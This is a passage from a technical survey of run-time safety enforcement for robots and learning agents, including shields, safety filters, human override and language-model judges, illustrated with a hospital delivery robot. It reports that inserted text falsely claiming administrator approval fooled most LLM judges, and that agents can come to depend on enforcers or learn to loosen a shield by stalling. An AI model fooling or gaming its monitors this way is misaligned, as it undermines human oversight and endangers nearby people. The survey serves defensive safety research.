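Even with the correct rule in its prompt, the agent broke it about as often as before. With the guard, task scores rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop. The violation rate of zero may be optimistic, since a separate ScienceWorld test over three repetitions recorded a rate of 16.7 per cent. The system produced accepted rules for only 10 of the 30 ScienceWorld task types.

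Zhao and colleagues also measured how often the agent found a permitted action after a refusal. They gave it the exact rule it had broken and two more attempts. It succeeded in 88.1 per cent of cases in WebShop but only 35.1 per cent in ScienceWorld. A robot therefore needs a safe fallback for when replanning fails, such as driving to a parking bay and calling for help.

The system also needs examples of failures to learn from. The hospital can tolerate a few parcels left at the wrong desk while the system learns, but it would have to get examples of collisions from simulation. The published tests don't show how well this would work, because all four benchmarks were text-based.

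### When an approved plan becomes wrong

In one of RoboGuard's trials, the user told the robot to find a person and drive into them. The map contained nobody at first, so RoboGuard was correct to generate no constraint and let the robot explore. Once the robot had found someone, RoboGuard added a constraint that blocked it from approaching them.

The same can happen without a malicious user. Suppose the hospital approves a robot's plan to visit ward 3 and then ward 5. Two minutes later, a patient in ward 3 tests positive for an infection, and the ward becomes an isolation ward. The unchanged plan now takes a contaminated robot into ward 5.

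The enforcer can guard against this by recording what its approval depends on. Software can apply the backward calculation that compilers use for single actions to a whole plan, starting from the last step and working out what must be true now for all the remaining steps to obey the rules. Here, the condition includes "ward 3 is not an isolation ward". The enforcer checks the condition whenever the map changes and requests a new plan if it no longer holds.

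This works only for facts that the map contains, so the robot also needs supervision while each step runs.

### Supervision after approval

The layer that Qin and colleagues place between an embodied agent and its skills stays active after it has approved a request. Its main functions are:

- Admission: the layer checks whether the skill is registered and permitted in the current environment. It can accept, reject or postpone the request, or refer it to a person.
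- Rule check: it compares the details of the request with limits on speed, force, location and retries. It can tighten the request, for example by lowering the speed.
- Monitoring: it watches sensor readings, progress and changes in the surroundings while the skill runs.
- Recovery: after a failure, it can retry, return to an earlier safe state, switch to a less risky mode, ask for a new plan or hand over to a person.
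- Human override: depending on the setting, people approve actions in advance, decide only the risky cases, interrupt, take direct control or review the record afterwards.

In the paper's example, a robot with an arm fetches an object from a shared workspace. The layer lets it drive to the workspace and locate the object, but lowers the permitted speed and force for the grasp. When a person comes close, the layer pauses the robot and calls a supervisor. The robot resumes once the area is clear. If its grip becomes unstable, the recovery function moves it to a safer position.

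The layer was compared with five alternatives in simulation, using 1,000 trials for each. Half the trials included an unauthorised request. In the others, something went wrong during execution, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. "Unsafe continuation" is the share of violations after which the robot carried on unsafely.

| Method | Unauthorised actions intercepted | Run-time violations detected | Unsafe continuation | Successful recovery |
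|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
| Fixed rules before execution | 59.5% | 0% | 100% | 46.0% |
| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Filter modelled on AutoRT | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 32.0% |
| Filter modelled on RoboGuard | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Full layer | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

AutoRT, an earlier system, screens a robot's proposed tasks against a written "constitution". Both filters intercepted as many unauthorised actions as the full layer, so the full layer's advantage lies in what happens after approval. The full layer still let some unauthorised requests through, with 17 of 507 passing both checks in one count. This is compatible with the proof that no request can bypass the checks, because these requests were checked and wrongly approved.

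The detection rate of 61.3 per cent is much weaker evidence than it looks, because the simulation has no real detector. Instead, the program randomly marks each violation as detected or missed, using a probability that Qin and colleagues set in advance. They chose 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for four kinds of environment, an average of 0.6, so the result mostly reflects the probabilities they chose.

They acknowledge this concern and ran the simulation with other settings. Detection rose from zero at the lowest sensitivity to 96.4 per cent at the highest, and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6 per cent to zero. This shows that more detection leads to fewer unsafe continuations in the simulation, but not how much a real monitor would detect. They also name false alarms as the drawback of high sensitivity, but they don't report them for this test.

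The two filters' scores of zero also follow from the design, because neither version monitors execution. Qin and colleagues built both versions. The original RoboGuard updates its constraints when the map changes, as it did when the robot found a person, so zero probably understates what the original can do.

The monitor detected only 24.8 per cent of cases in which a person came too close, which was its lowest detection rate and the one most relevant to the hospital's rule. By design, it checked for these cases only in environments shared with people. A hospital would switch this check on everywhere, and the detection rate would then depend on the robot's sensors.

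### Approval deadlines and places to wait

Qin and colleagues also tested human override, using approvals that the program drew at random. The layer blocked every risky request that lacked approval, and without the override function all of these requests went ahead. Because the approvals were random, the test did not measure how well or how quickly people decide.

A plan helps with speed because it shows which approvals the robot will need. If the robot needs a nurse's consent at the isolation ward, 4 minutes away, it can send the request as it leaves the mail room. Suppose the request goes to the operator from the earlier queue, who receives 60 an hour and can handle 80. The chance that it is still waiting when the robot arrives is

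$$\frac{60}{80}\,e^{-(80-60)\times 4/60}\approx 20\ \text{per cent}.$$

On one trip in five, the robot has to wait at the ward. It needs a place, such as a marked bay, where it can stay as long as necessary without breaking a rule. The designer can build this into the planning problem by making "the robot is in a waiting bay" a precondition of every step that needs approval.

The robot also needs a time limit on waiting. If it carries medicine that must be back in a refrigerator within 30 minutes of collection, and the return trip takes 5 minutes, it has to leave the bay by minute 25 even if nobody has answered. The plan should therefore include a second branch for returning without an answer, and the enforcer should check that branch as carefully as the first.

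If the layer itself fails, Qin and colleagues' design halts all actions, which they acknowledge could cause failures in urgent situations. The delivery robot's fallback controller should therefore be able to move the robot out of a fire doorway without the layer's help.

### Actions that cannot be undone

In Qin and colleagues' simulation, rollback (returning to an earlier safe state) succeeded in only 53.3 per cent of cases, partly because some skills had no way to return to such a state. Where rollback was possible, each attempt worked 88 to 92 per cent of the time.

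A rollback may run successfully and still cause damage, because whether an action is reversible depends on the situation as well as the skill. Qin and colleagues' sample description of a grasping skill lists "release and retract" as its rollback. That is sensible for a box on a table, but a glass vial held above the floor would fall and could break. For fragile objects, they suggest that a real robot may need to pause and ask a person to confirm the next step.

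Planning can reduce the problem by placing checks and approvals before irreversible steps. A robot can take a medicine back to the pharmacy until it hands it to the patient, but no recovery routine helps once the patient has swallowed it. The hospital can write the required order as SometimeBefore(medicine handed over, identity confirmed), and the planner will then discard any plan that hands over the medicine before confirming identity.

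Retries need limits for the same reason. If each attempt to grasp a vial has a 2 per cent chance of dropping it, a first attempt and three retries carry a total risk of up to

$$1-0.98^4\approx 7.8\ \text{per cent}.$$

Three retries are reasonable for a lift button, where a failed attempt wastes only a few seconds. With the vial, the robot should probably call someone after the first failure.

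## Errors in perception and in the model of the world

Suppose the robot is driving at 2 metres per second towards a visitor who is standing still. With its usual braking of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 1 metre to stop, so the enforcer is set to brake when the visitor is 2 metres away. The vision system overestimates the distance by 0.8 metres because the visitor is wearing a dark coat. The robot therefore brakes at 1.2 metres and stops 20 centimetres from the visitor.

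On another day the vision system measures every distance correctly, but the robot is carrying a heavy load of saline and can brake at only 1.25 metres per second squared, so it needs 1.6 metres to stop. The enforcer starts braking at 2 metres, as planned, and the robot stops 40 centimetres from the visitor.

The accident with the dark coat happened because the enforcer's estimate of the current state was wrong, and a better camera would prevent it. A better camera would not help with the saline, because there the state was correct but the enforcer's model of what would happen next was wrong.

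### Acting safely in every possible state

Sometimes the robot can't see what it needs to know, such as the position of a visitor who has stepped behind a row of linen trolleys. A shield can keep a list of all the squares where the visitor might be. After each step, it adds every square the visitor could have reached and removes those that the latest image rules out. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields on such lists, called belief supports.

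The shield permits an action only if the robot can still obey the rule afterwards, whatever it observes next and whichever entry on the list is true. A separate safe response for each entry is not enough. Suppose the robot is going too fast to stop and the visitor may be on the left or the right. Steering right is safe if the visitor is on the left, and steering left is safe if the visitor is on the right, but no single command is safe in both cases. The shield has to slow the robot before it gets into this situation.

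The designer must know which changes of state are possible and what the robot might observe in each state, but doesn't need to know how likely each change is. For a rule that only forbids something, the model may include changes that never happen, as long as it includes every change that can. If the shield must also keep the robot's goal within reach, the model must include all the possible changes and no others.

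Carr and colleagues tested six grid tasks, such as getting past patrolling robots that the agent could see only some of the time. In 5,000 training episodes, one learning method broke the rule in an average of 3,153 without a shield and in none with one. The zero follows from the proof, because the simulations matched the shield's model. Giving the learner the list of possible states, without a shield, did not make its exploration safe. In one task, the shield blocked two directions and the agent scanned the grid instead, which shortened the list of possible states. The delivery robot could likewise slow down and look behind the trolleys.

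### Perception that is usually right

This method fails when perception can make almost any mistake. If the vision system occasionally reports an empty corridor when somebody is there, no image can rule out a person in the corridor. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, tested Carr and colleagues' shield on a simulated aircraft that taxis by camera. The shield blocked almost every run from the first step, because it treats a state with a probability of 0.01 per cent the same as one with a probability of 49 per cent.

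One alternative is to leave the least likely states off the list. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, use conformal prediction, which makes the vision system output a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The shield then permits only actions that are safe in every state in the set. In tests on a small simulated robot that stood in for a taxiing aircraft, raising the probability reduced failures but made the sets larger, so the shield more often had no action to permit and the robot got stuck. At 95 per cent, the robot completed its run more often than with a shield that used only the vision system's single best guess. At higher levels it completed fewer runs because it got stuck so often.

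The 95 per cent figure holds only if the images the robot sees in operation resemble those used for calibration. A shield changes where the robot goes, and therefore what it sees. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new images with the shield on and recalibrating, but leave this for later work.

Scarbro and Mangal avoid that problem by estimating the vision system's error rates separately for each true state. They know these rates only from a limited number of labelled examples, so they use a range for each one. Suppose the robot is waiting at a blind corner, and earlier images put the chance $b$ that the corner is clear between 40 and 60 per cent. The vision system now reports "clear". It gives this report for 70 to 90 per cent of clear corners ($w_1$) and 20 to 40 per cent of occupied ones ($w_2$). By Bayes' rule, the new chance that the corner is clear is

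$$b'=\frac{b\,w_1}{b\,w_1+(1-b)\,w_2}.$$

The least favourable values, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4, give 54 per cent, and the most favourable give 87. If the shield requires at least 60 per cent even with the least favourable values, it blocks the turn. A shield that used the middle of each range would get 73 per cent and allow the turn. The 60 per cent threshold is only for illustration and would be far too low for a hospital.

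The table shows results for the aircraft and for a grid with hidden obstacles, from 200 short runs each. Every shield used the threshold that gave it the fewest failures.

| Shield | Aircraft: failed | Aircraft: stuck | Grid: failed | Grid: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| History, single estimates | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| History, ranges | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |
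| History, ranges approximated by sampling | 26.5% | 26.5% | 8% | 86% |

Using ranges instead of single estimates prevented some failures, but the aircraft still failed in a quarter of runs. The full calculation was too slow for two larger tasks. In one of them, balancing a pole, each observation nearly identified the state, and all the shields that could run did about equally well.

Scarbro and Mangal assume that the designer knows exactly how states change and that the true error rates lie within the ranges. New lighting in the corridor could invalidate the ranges. Their guarantee also weakens quickly with time. If each action is safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the guarantee for 20 actions is

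$$0.95^{20}\approx 36\ \text{per cent},$$

and the delivery robot issues 20 commands a second. The actual safety record may be much better, but the proof doesn't establish that.

In these experiments, a run ends when the agent gets stuck, but a moving robot still needs a command. Scarbro and colleagues mention taking another reading, halting or alerting an operator, but leave the choice open.

### Missed breaches and wrongful blocks

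Ray's theorem about safety properties assumed that the enforcer's predicates are always right. A second theorem covers predicates that can be wrong. Suppose a detector at a doorway gives a high, medium or low score for "a person is behind the door", with these frequencies:

| Score | Somebody is there | Nobody is there |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 10% |
| Medium | 9% | 30% |
| Low | 1% | 60% |

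If the enforcer blocks the robot only on high scores, it misses 10 per cent of people and wrongly blocks 10 per cent of safe passages. Blocking on medium scores as well reduces the misses to 1 per cent but raises the wrongly blocked passages to 40 per cent, and the enforcer would have to block every time to miss nobody.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics to show that this trade-off has an exact limit. For a given rate of misses, the enforcer makes the fewest wrongful blocks by blocking the cases with the strongest evidence of a breach and choosing at random in borderline ones. To miss 5 per cent of people, it would block all cases with high scores and a random five-ninths of those with medium scores, wrongly blocking about 27 per cent of safe passages. No software can do better using the same scores. Improvement requires new information, for example from a depth sensor, and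 even that may not help at the miss rate the hospital has chosen.

Ray measured the trade-off with 23 language-model judges, which had to tell 35 malicious instructions from 97 legitimate ones. With a target of missing at most 10 per cent of malicious instructions, one of the better judges missed 1 per cent but wrongly blocked 78 per cent of the legitimate ones. With a target of 5 per cent, the calibration made every judge block everything because the sample was too small. Each calibration used only 17 or 18 malicious instructions, and the method adds one imaginary miss as a precaution, so even a judge that missed none was counted as missing one in 18 or 19, which is more than 5 per cent.

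Calibration also fails if someone manipulates what the judge sees. When Ray inserted short text claiming that an administrator had approved the action, the miss rates of 8 of 11 judges rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

### Why logs without blocking can mislead

The limit above applies to a single decision, but a block also changes what the agent does next. Ray proves with a small example that two systems can produce identical logs when nothing blocks them and still need very different amounts of blocking.

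The example, adapted to the hospital, has two robots that each approach a door with a 10 per cent chance of somebody standing behind it. The sensor gives no useful information, so an enforcer that must prevent every breach has to block both. If nothing blocks them, both robots drive through and meet nobody else, and their logs look the same. After a block, one robot returns to its bay, but the other tries a second door with the same risk and the enforcer has to block it again. On average, the enforcer wrongly blocks the first robot 0.9 times per delivery and the second robot 1.8 times. No analysis of logs recorded without the enforcer could reveal this difference, however many deliveries they covered.

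Ray also ran a tool-using language-model agent with and without an enforcer, in 949 episodes each. A strict enforcer reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, but it blocked 78 per cent of calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25.4 to 18.0 per cent. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, 34 attacks succeeded only without this enforcer and 5 succeeded only with it. With a more lenient enforcer, 29 attacks succeeded only without it and 22 only with it. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with an enforcer to the agent behaving differently after a call is blocked, though ordinary variation between runs might account for some of them.

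The hospital can estimate how often the detector is wrong by recording the robot with blocking switched off, but it has to run the robot with blocking switched on to find out how many deliveries the enforcer will delay.

### Guarding against a range of models

The heavy load of saline made the enforcer's model wrong even though its perception of the corridor was correct. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) tests this kind of error in simulation by changing a system's mass and braking force. With an outdated shield, collisions occurred mainly when the mass was high or the braking force was low. Correcting the shield's parameters eliminated the collisions, but the shield then intervened more often when the brakes were weak. This correction requires knowing the new values.

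When the enforcer learns the values from samples, it can allow for error in its estimates. Suppose the wheels slip in 5 of 1,000 test passes and every slip would break the distance rule. The estimated risk is 0.5 per cent per pass, which is within a limit of 1 per cent. But a standard 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.16 to 1.16 per cent, so the true risk may exceed the limit. With 50 slips in 10,000 passes, the upper end falls to about 0.66 per cent, and the enforcer can let the robot pass.

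The robust shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues applies this reasoning to every transition in the model. It treats the choice of probabilities as a game in which an opponent may pick the most dangerous values within the intervals, and the agent must divide its risk budget to stay within the limit even then. Each interval must be wider than in the example because the 95 per cent confidence must cover all the intervals at once.

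The method still requires the designer to supply the states and say which of them break the rule. It also needs a simulator in which the software can try every action in every state, at least in a simplified model that keeps what matters for safety. Finally, the designer must know either which transitions are possible or the smallest probability that any possible transition can have, because no number of samples can prove that an unseen event never happens. Even with no slips in 1,000 passes, the interval for the probability of a slip would extend to almost 0.4 per cent.

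Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested shields on two versions of each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Shields built from best estimates often failed to meet the required level of safety with small or moderate samples. The robust shields met it wherever the software could build them, but agents using them earned less reward until there was enough data. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could satisfy the limit. Each safety figure came from only 15 test episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the tests could easily miss a rare failure. If the samples come from a simulator, the guarantee covers the simulated floor, and the hospital's real floor may be more slippery.

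### Shields for unknown surroundings

A shield can also start with no model and learn one while the agent trains. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a shield that records what follows each sequence of actions and builds an automaton from the records. The shield merges situations that have led to the same outcomes, so it can block an untried action that resembles one that caused harm. It treats actions as safe until there is evidence against them, since blocking everything unknown would prevent the agent from learning.

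Some breaches must therefore occur before the shield can prevent similar ones. Waga and colleagues prove safety only in the limit, once the agent has explored enough for the automaton to capture everything relevant. They also assume that the actions of the agent and its surroundings fully determine the outcome, so they removed hidden randomness from their test tasks.

The shield reduced the number of training episodes with undesired events in all seven tasks, by about 77 per cent in a car-racing game. In the task most like a hospital corridor, where a robot must avoid another robot on a small grid, the number fell only from 6,996 to 5,623. The policies from this training were safe in 73 per cent of test runs, compared with 80 per cent for policies trained without a shield. Waga and colleagues suggest that the shield had also blocked useful exploration by treating different situations as the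 same.

*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) starts from a trained prediction model and widens the safety margin when recent predictions have been wrong. For example, a loaded robot that keeps stopping later than predicted would stay further from people. The margin can grow only after errors have appeared, so this offers little protection on the first hard stop. Heck and colleagues say that shields with adaptable models could be combined with their own shield to give provable safety, but only if the model's accuracy is formally guaranteed.

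### Repairing a specification

The problem is sometimes an event that the designer ruled out, rather than a wrong number. For example, the designer may have assumed that nobody would stand behind the robot in the fire doorway during an alarm. When the nurse stands there, the doorway rule conflicts with the distance rule.

Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, present software that changes the specification in such cases. GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1, is a form of temporal logic that lists assumptions about the surroundings separately from guarantees about the system. The guarantees have to hold only if the assumptions do. The repair works as follows:

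1. A checker compares events with the assumptions and pauses the agent when one of them fails.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
3. A solver tests whether the system can still keep all its guarantees.
4. If it can't, the program weakens the guarantees as well.
5. The solver builds a new shield, and the agent continues.

One test used a mine pump that had to run when the water was high and stay off when methane was present. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occurred together. When they did, the software changed the first rule so that high water required the pump to run only if there was no methane. In *Seaquest*, the submarine game, oxygen began to run out twice as fast as assumed. The software kept the guarantee that the submarine never runs out of oxygen and dropped some obligations to reach divers.

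In the pump test, a fixed shield that enforced both original guarantees succeeded in every training run but in none after the assumption failed. The same happened in *Seaquest*. The adaptive shield succeeded in every run of both tests, before and after the change, but success here means obeying the repaired guarantees, which the software had weakened. For the fire doorway, a repair might let the robot stay put while the nurse is behind it, or let it drive up to her. The hospital would accept only the first, so it has to state in advance which guarantees the software may never weaken.

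The designer also has to describe the situation as a finite set of yes-or-no facts, which is difficult for continuous motion. Georgescu and colleagues add that repeated repairs can take too long for large specifications.

### When the enforcer finds that its model is wrong

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025), a thesis on shielding, acknowledges that its shield's behaviour is undefined when events contradict the model, and Georgescu and colleagues say the same about the shield they replace. If events contradict its model, the shield by Alshiekh and colleagues permits every action from then on, which is a dangerous default for a robot among patients.

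Suppose the loaded robot stops at a lift with nobody nearby, and the enforcer detects that it needed 1.6 metres to stop instead of 1. Handing over to the fallback controller isn't enough by itself, because the designer used the same wrong braking distance to calculate that controller's safe region. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that a planner and its model of the world can share an error, and recommends that different layers of protection rely on partly independent evidence.

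The fallback for this situation should therefore depend on as little of the model as possible. A low speed makes many errors harmless. At 0.5 metres per second, the robot can stop within 25 centimetres even if its brakes reach only 0.5 metres per second squared, a quarter of their usual strength. The enforcer could limit the robot to that speed, send it to the nearest waiting bay and call a technician. If the error appears while the robot is close to someone, the robot should brake as hard as it can or turn away, whichever leaves more room under the most pessimistic figures. This response is not proven safe, but it is better than continuing to rely on a model that has just failed.

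It is often unclear at first whether an error lies in perception or in the model of the world. If a robot ends up 60 centimetres closer to a wall than predicted, either its brakes are weak or its distance sensor is wrong. Until a second source, such as a count of wheel turns, shows which, the enforcer should assume both longer stopping distances and larger measurement errors. A second camera with the same vision software would be a poor check, because something that misleads one, such as a dark coat, could mislead both.

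The survey also points out that run-time assurance needs a backup and a condition for switching to it, as well as an alarm. The hospital has to set that condition in advance. If the robot returns to its bay after one late stop, a crumb under a wheel can cause that stop and end the robot's shift, but if it returns only after ten, a robot with weak brakes will make nine more runs after the first late stop. Monitors derived from a proof make the condition exact by checking whether each observed movement fits the model.

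Returning to normal operation requires more caution than slowing down. Software can safely lower the assumed braking strength on its own, although this makes deliveries slower. If it could also raise the figure, a few good stops on a dry floor might restore the original error, so a technician should confirm any change that loosens the robot's limits.

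## Learning while rules are enforced

Unlike a finished policy, a policy that is still learning adapts to the enforcer's corrections. The robot learns from what happens after it proposes an action, which depends partly on the enforcer. If the robot drives too fast towards a wall during training and the enforcer always brakes in time, the robot's experience gives it no reason to slow down, so it may learn to rely on the enforcer to brake.

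### Credit for a corrected action

Many learning algorithms keep an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward the robot can still earn if it takes action $a$ in state $s$. After each step, the algorithm moves the estimate towards the latest evidence:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\beta\Big(r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Big).$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step, $s'$ is the next state and $\beta$ sets how far the estimate moves. In this example, $\beta$ is 0.5 and $\gamma$ is 1.

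The robot is at the door of the forbidden waiting room. It estimates 10 points for "forward" and 5 for "turn back", so it proposes "forward". The enforcer executes "turn back" instead. The robot loses 1 point on this step and estimates 7 more from the corridor, for a total of 6. The designer has to decide which estimate to update with this total.

| What the algorithm credits | New estimate for "forward" | New estimate for "turn back" | What the robot goes on to propose |
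|---|---|---|---|
| The proposed action | 8 | 5 | "Forward", whose estimate settles at 6 |
| The executed action | 10 | 5.5 | "Forward", whose estimate stays at 10 |
| The proposed action, minus a penalty of 2 | 7 | 5 | "Turn back", after three corrections |
| The executed action, and the proposed one minus the penalty | 7 | 5.5 | "Turn back", after two corrections |

If the robot credits the action it proposed, it learns that proposing "forward" is worth 6 points, which is correct as long as the enforcer is there. If it occasionally tries "turn back", it finds that this is also worth 6 and has no reason to prefer either action. If the robot instead credits the action that was executed, it learns the right value for "turn back" but never corrects its mistaken estimate of 10 for "forward".

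A penalty for being corrected breaks the tie. It can be small, because the enforcer never lets the robot collect the 10 points for the shortcut. It also doesn't lower the best achievable return, as long as the robot can avoid the penalty by proposing the replacement action itself. A robot that chooses from a short list of speeds can't always do this if the fallback controller can set any speed.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends tying the reward to the executed action. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) expected this to suit only off-policy algorithms, which can learn from actions that the current policy didn't choose. On-policy algorithms, such as proximal policy optimization (PPO), assume that the current policy chose the actions they learn from, and replacing an action violates that assumption.

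The experiments used a simulated drone that had to hover in place despite disturbances, with ten training runs for each set-up. The table shows results for finished policies when the enforcer replaced unsafe actions with random safe ones. Rewards closer to zero are better. TD3 is an off-policy algorithm.

| Credit | PPO: reward | PPO: actions replaced | TD3: reward | TD3: actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
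| Proposed action | −0.13 | 2% | −0.19 | 12% |
| Executed action | −0.42 | 82% | −0.18 | 7% |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.11 | 0% | −0.21 | 13% |
| Both | −0.38 | 32% | −0.21 | 6% |

Crediting the executed action badly damaged PPO's learning but made little difference to TD3. Averaged over five algorithms, the penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions, although it didn't help TD3 here.

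### When learning still converges

An enforcer that always responds in the same way can be folded into the MDP. If $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and the enforcer replaces a forbidden action with action $b$ with probability $\pi_r(b\mid s)$, the learner experiences

$$T'(s,a,s')=\begin{cases}T(s,a,s') & \text{if the enforcer permits } a,\\[2pt] \sum_b \pi_r(b\mid s)\,T(s,b,s') & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

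The rewards change in the same way. The result is another MDP with the same states and actions, so an algorithm that converges on MDPs in general also converges on this one.

The corrections must depend only on information in the learner's state. For the disinfection rule, the enforcer stores whether the robot is contaminated. If the learner's state omits this, "enter ward 3" sometimes works and sometimes fails in situations that look identical to the learner. Adding the enforcer's memory to the learner's input solves this.

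*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that if a filter prevents every breach and intervenes no more than necessary, a learner trained with it converges to the best policy that obeys the rule. This result applies to the policy and filter together, so the filter has to stay on. If the filter intervenes too early, the learner converges to the best behaviour the filter allows, which may be slower than the rule requires.

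The argument fails if the enforcer changes during training. Suppose the filter lets the robot hold its speed 1.5 metres from the one-metre line. A technician then lowers the braking strength that the filter assumes, and the same command in the same state now leads to hard braking. The learner no longer faces a single MDP, and its stored experience describes the old filter. Once the changes stop, learning can converge again as new experience replaces the old.

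The problem is worse if the enforcer changes in response to the learner. Jansen and colleagues weaken their shield when the agent stops making progress, so an agent could learn to loosen the rule by stalling. Adding the shield's current setting to the state would restore a single, larger MDP, but stalling might still be the best policy in it. Heck and colleagues showed that updating a shield during a run can also make it unsafe.

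A filter that changes during training can still work in practice. *FAITH* (2026) trained a filter and a policy together. It then froze the finished filter, trained a PPO policy through it, and got similar results.

### Masking, replacement and projection

Krasowski and colleagues also compared three interventions. Masking restricts the agent to safe actions before it chooses, like a pre-shield. Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a random safe one or one from the fallback controller. Projection swaps it for the closest safe action, like a barrier filter. All three used the same safe set, and no breaches occurred during or after training, either on the drone or on a pendulum that had to stay upright.

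These are the drone's rewards after training, when the algorithm credited the proposed action without a penalty and replacement used random safe actions:

| Algorithm | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous actions | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| TD3, continuous actions | −0.19 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| DQN, fixed list of actions | −0.05 | −0.09 | −0.15 |

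Replacement performed best on average, but projection was best for one algorithm and masking for another. The PPO results varied widely, with standard deviations between 0.06 and 0.16. These results are weak evidence for choosing a method for a hospital robot, and practical differences may matter more.

Masking is easy to implement for a fixed list of actions. The continuous version shrinks the full range of commands around its centre, so it needs safe commands that form a range with the same centre. Near a patient, the delivery robot's safe accelerations might run from −2 to −1.5 metres per second squared, out of a full range from −2 to 2. No range centred on zero fits inside the safe range.

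Small rounding errors left projection's optimisation problem without a solution. Projection also tended to put the drone in states where few safe actions remained at the next step. Krasowski and colleagues recommend it mainly to designers who already have a barrier function or a predictive filter.

### Training with and without an enforcer

Comparisons between protected and unprotected learners can easily be unfair. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) reran earlier studies and found, for example, that some had changed the starting conditions only for the protected agents. When they corrected such differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared.

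They then trained 880 agents of their own on a pendulum and on spacecraft docking in two and three dimensions, with ten random seeds per set-up. They tested each finished agent 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off. The table shows averages for PPO agents docking in two dimensions. The filter enforced speed limits by switching to a fallback controller.

| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps with an intervention, filter on | Steps in breach, filter off |
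|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 60% | 47% | 269 of 451 | 132 of 261 |
| No filter, breaches penalised | 67% | 68% | 1.0 of 763 | 1.1 of 759 |
| Filter | 85% | 83% | 242 of 349 | 155 of 230 |
| Filter, interventions penalised | 88% | 89% | 1.1 of 710 | 1.2 of 703 |
| Filter, executed action credited | 0% | 0% | 371 of 371 | 18 of 18 |

The agent trained with a filter but no penalty docked almost as often when the filter was off, but it broke the speed limits on about two-thirds of its steps. Its success rate alone was therefore misleading about whether it needed the filter. Penalizing interventions during training nearly eliminated these breaches, although docking took two to three times as long. Crediting the executed action failed completely, consistent with the drone results for PPO.

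Across all the experiments, penalising breaches without a filter gave the most consistent results. This method lets the agent break rules while it learns, which is acceptable for a simulated spacecraft but not for a robot learning among patients. When training must be safe, Hamilton and colleagues recommend using a filter and penalising the agent whenever the filter intervenes. Their agents trained with SAC, an off-policy algorithm, rarely docked, partly because the rewards had been tuned for PPO. The experiments are therefore weak evidence about which type of algorithm works better with a filter.

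*Learning When to Act* (2026) also found that training with a filter and a penalty helps. Its agents choose how long to wait between control updates, and longer waits are better. Without the filter and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds for a pendulum, from 0.308 to 0.167 for a pole balanced on a cart, and from 0.281 to 0.222 for a quadrotor. The test removed both at once, so it can't show how much each contributed.

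Besides their test with a pursuer, Pranger and Könighofer tried their tool, Tempest, on a small grid where the agent had to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with a 10 per cent chance of slipping. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for falling into the lava. They compared ordinary PPO with a version that accepts a list of permitted actions, using five runs for each setting. With a shield that limited risk to 1 or 0.1 per cent, the agent earned high rewards early in training and rarely fell in. Without a shield, it eventually earned a reasonable reward but kept falling in throughout training. Both tests used only pre-shields and never removed them after training, so they don't show whether the agents came to depend on the shields.

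Enforcement can also slow learning. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, visiting unsafe states can help an agent generalise, and a restrictive shield may keep it from finding the best policy.

### Removing the enforcer

An agent depends on its enforcer if it can't behave safely and complete its task without it. Hamilton and colleagues found that, with the same set-up, dependence forms in some training runs and not in others. With a filter that simulated its fallback controller, PPO agents trained without a penalty docked in 92 per cent of two-dimensional tests with the filter on and 34 per cent with it off. A penalty narrowed the gap, with agents docking in 73 per cent of tests with the filter on and 46 per cent with it off. In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty docked in 89 per cent of tests with the filter on and 92 per cent with it off.

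The failure can be far worse. Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026), in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, trained teams of simulated robots with SAC and a barrier filter. When these teams ran without the filter, they had collisions in 98 per cent of episodes. They give two reasons. Many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe command, so the learner overvalues them, as in the waiting-room example. The filter also keeps the robots out of near-collisions, so the policy has no experience of getting out of one.

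Their remedy deals with both causes:

1. The algorithm learns only from executed actions and never relies on an estimate for an action missing from its records. A mistaken 10 for "forward" would therefore do no harm.
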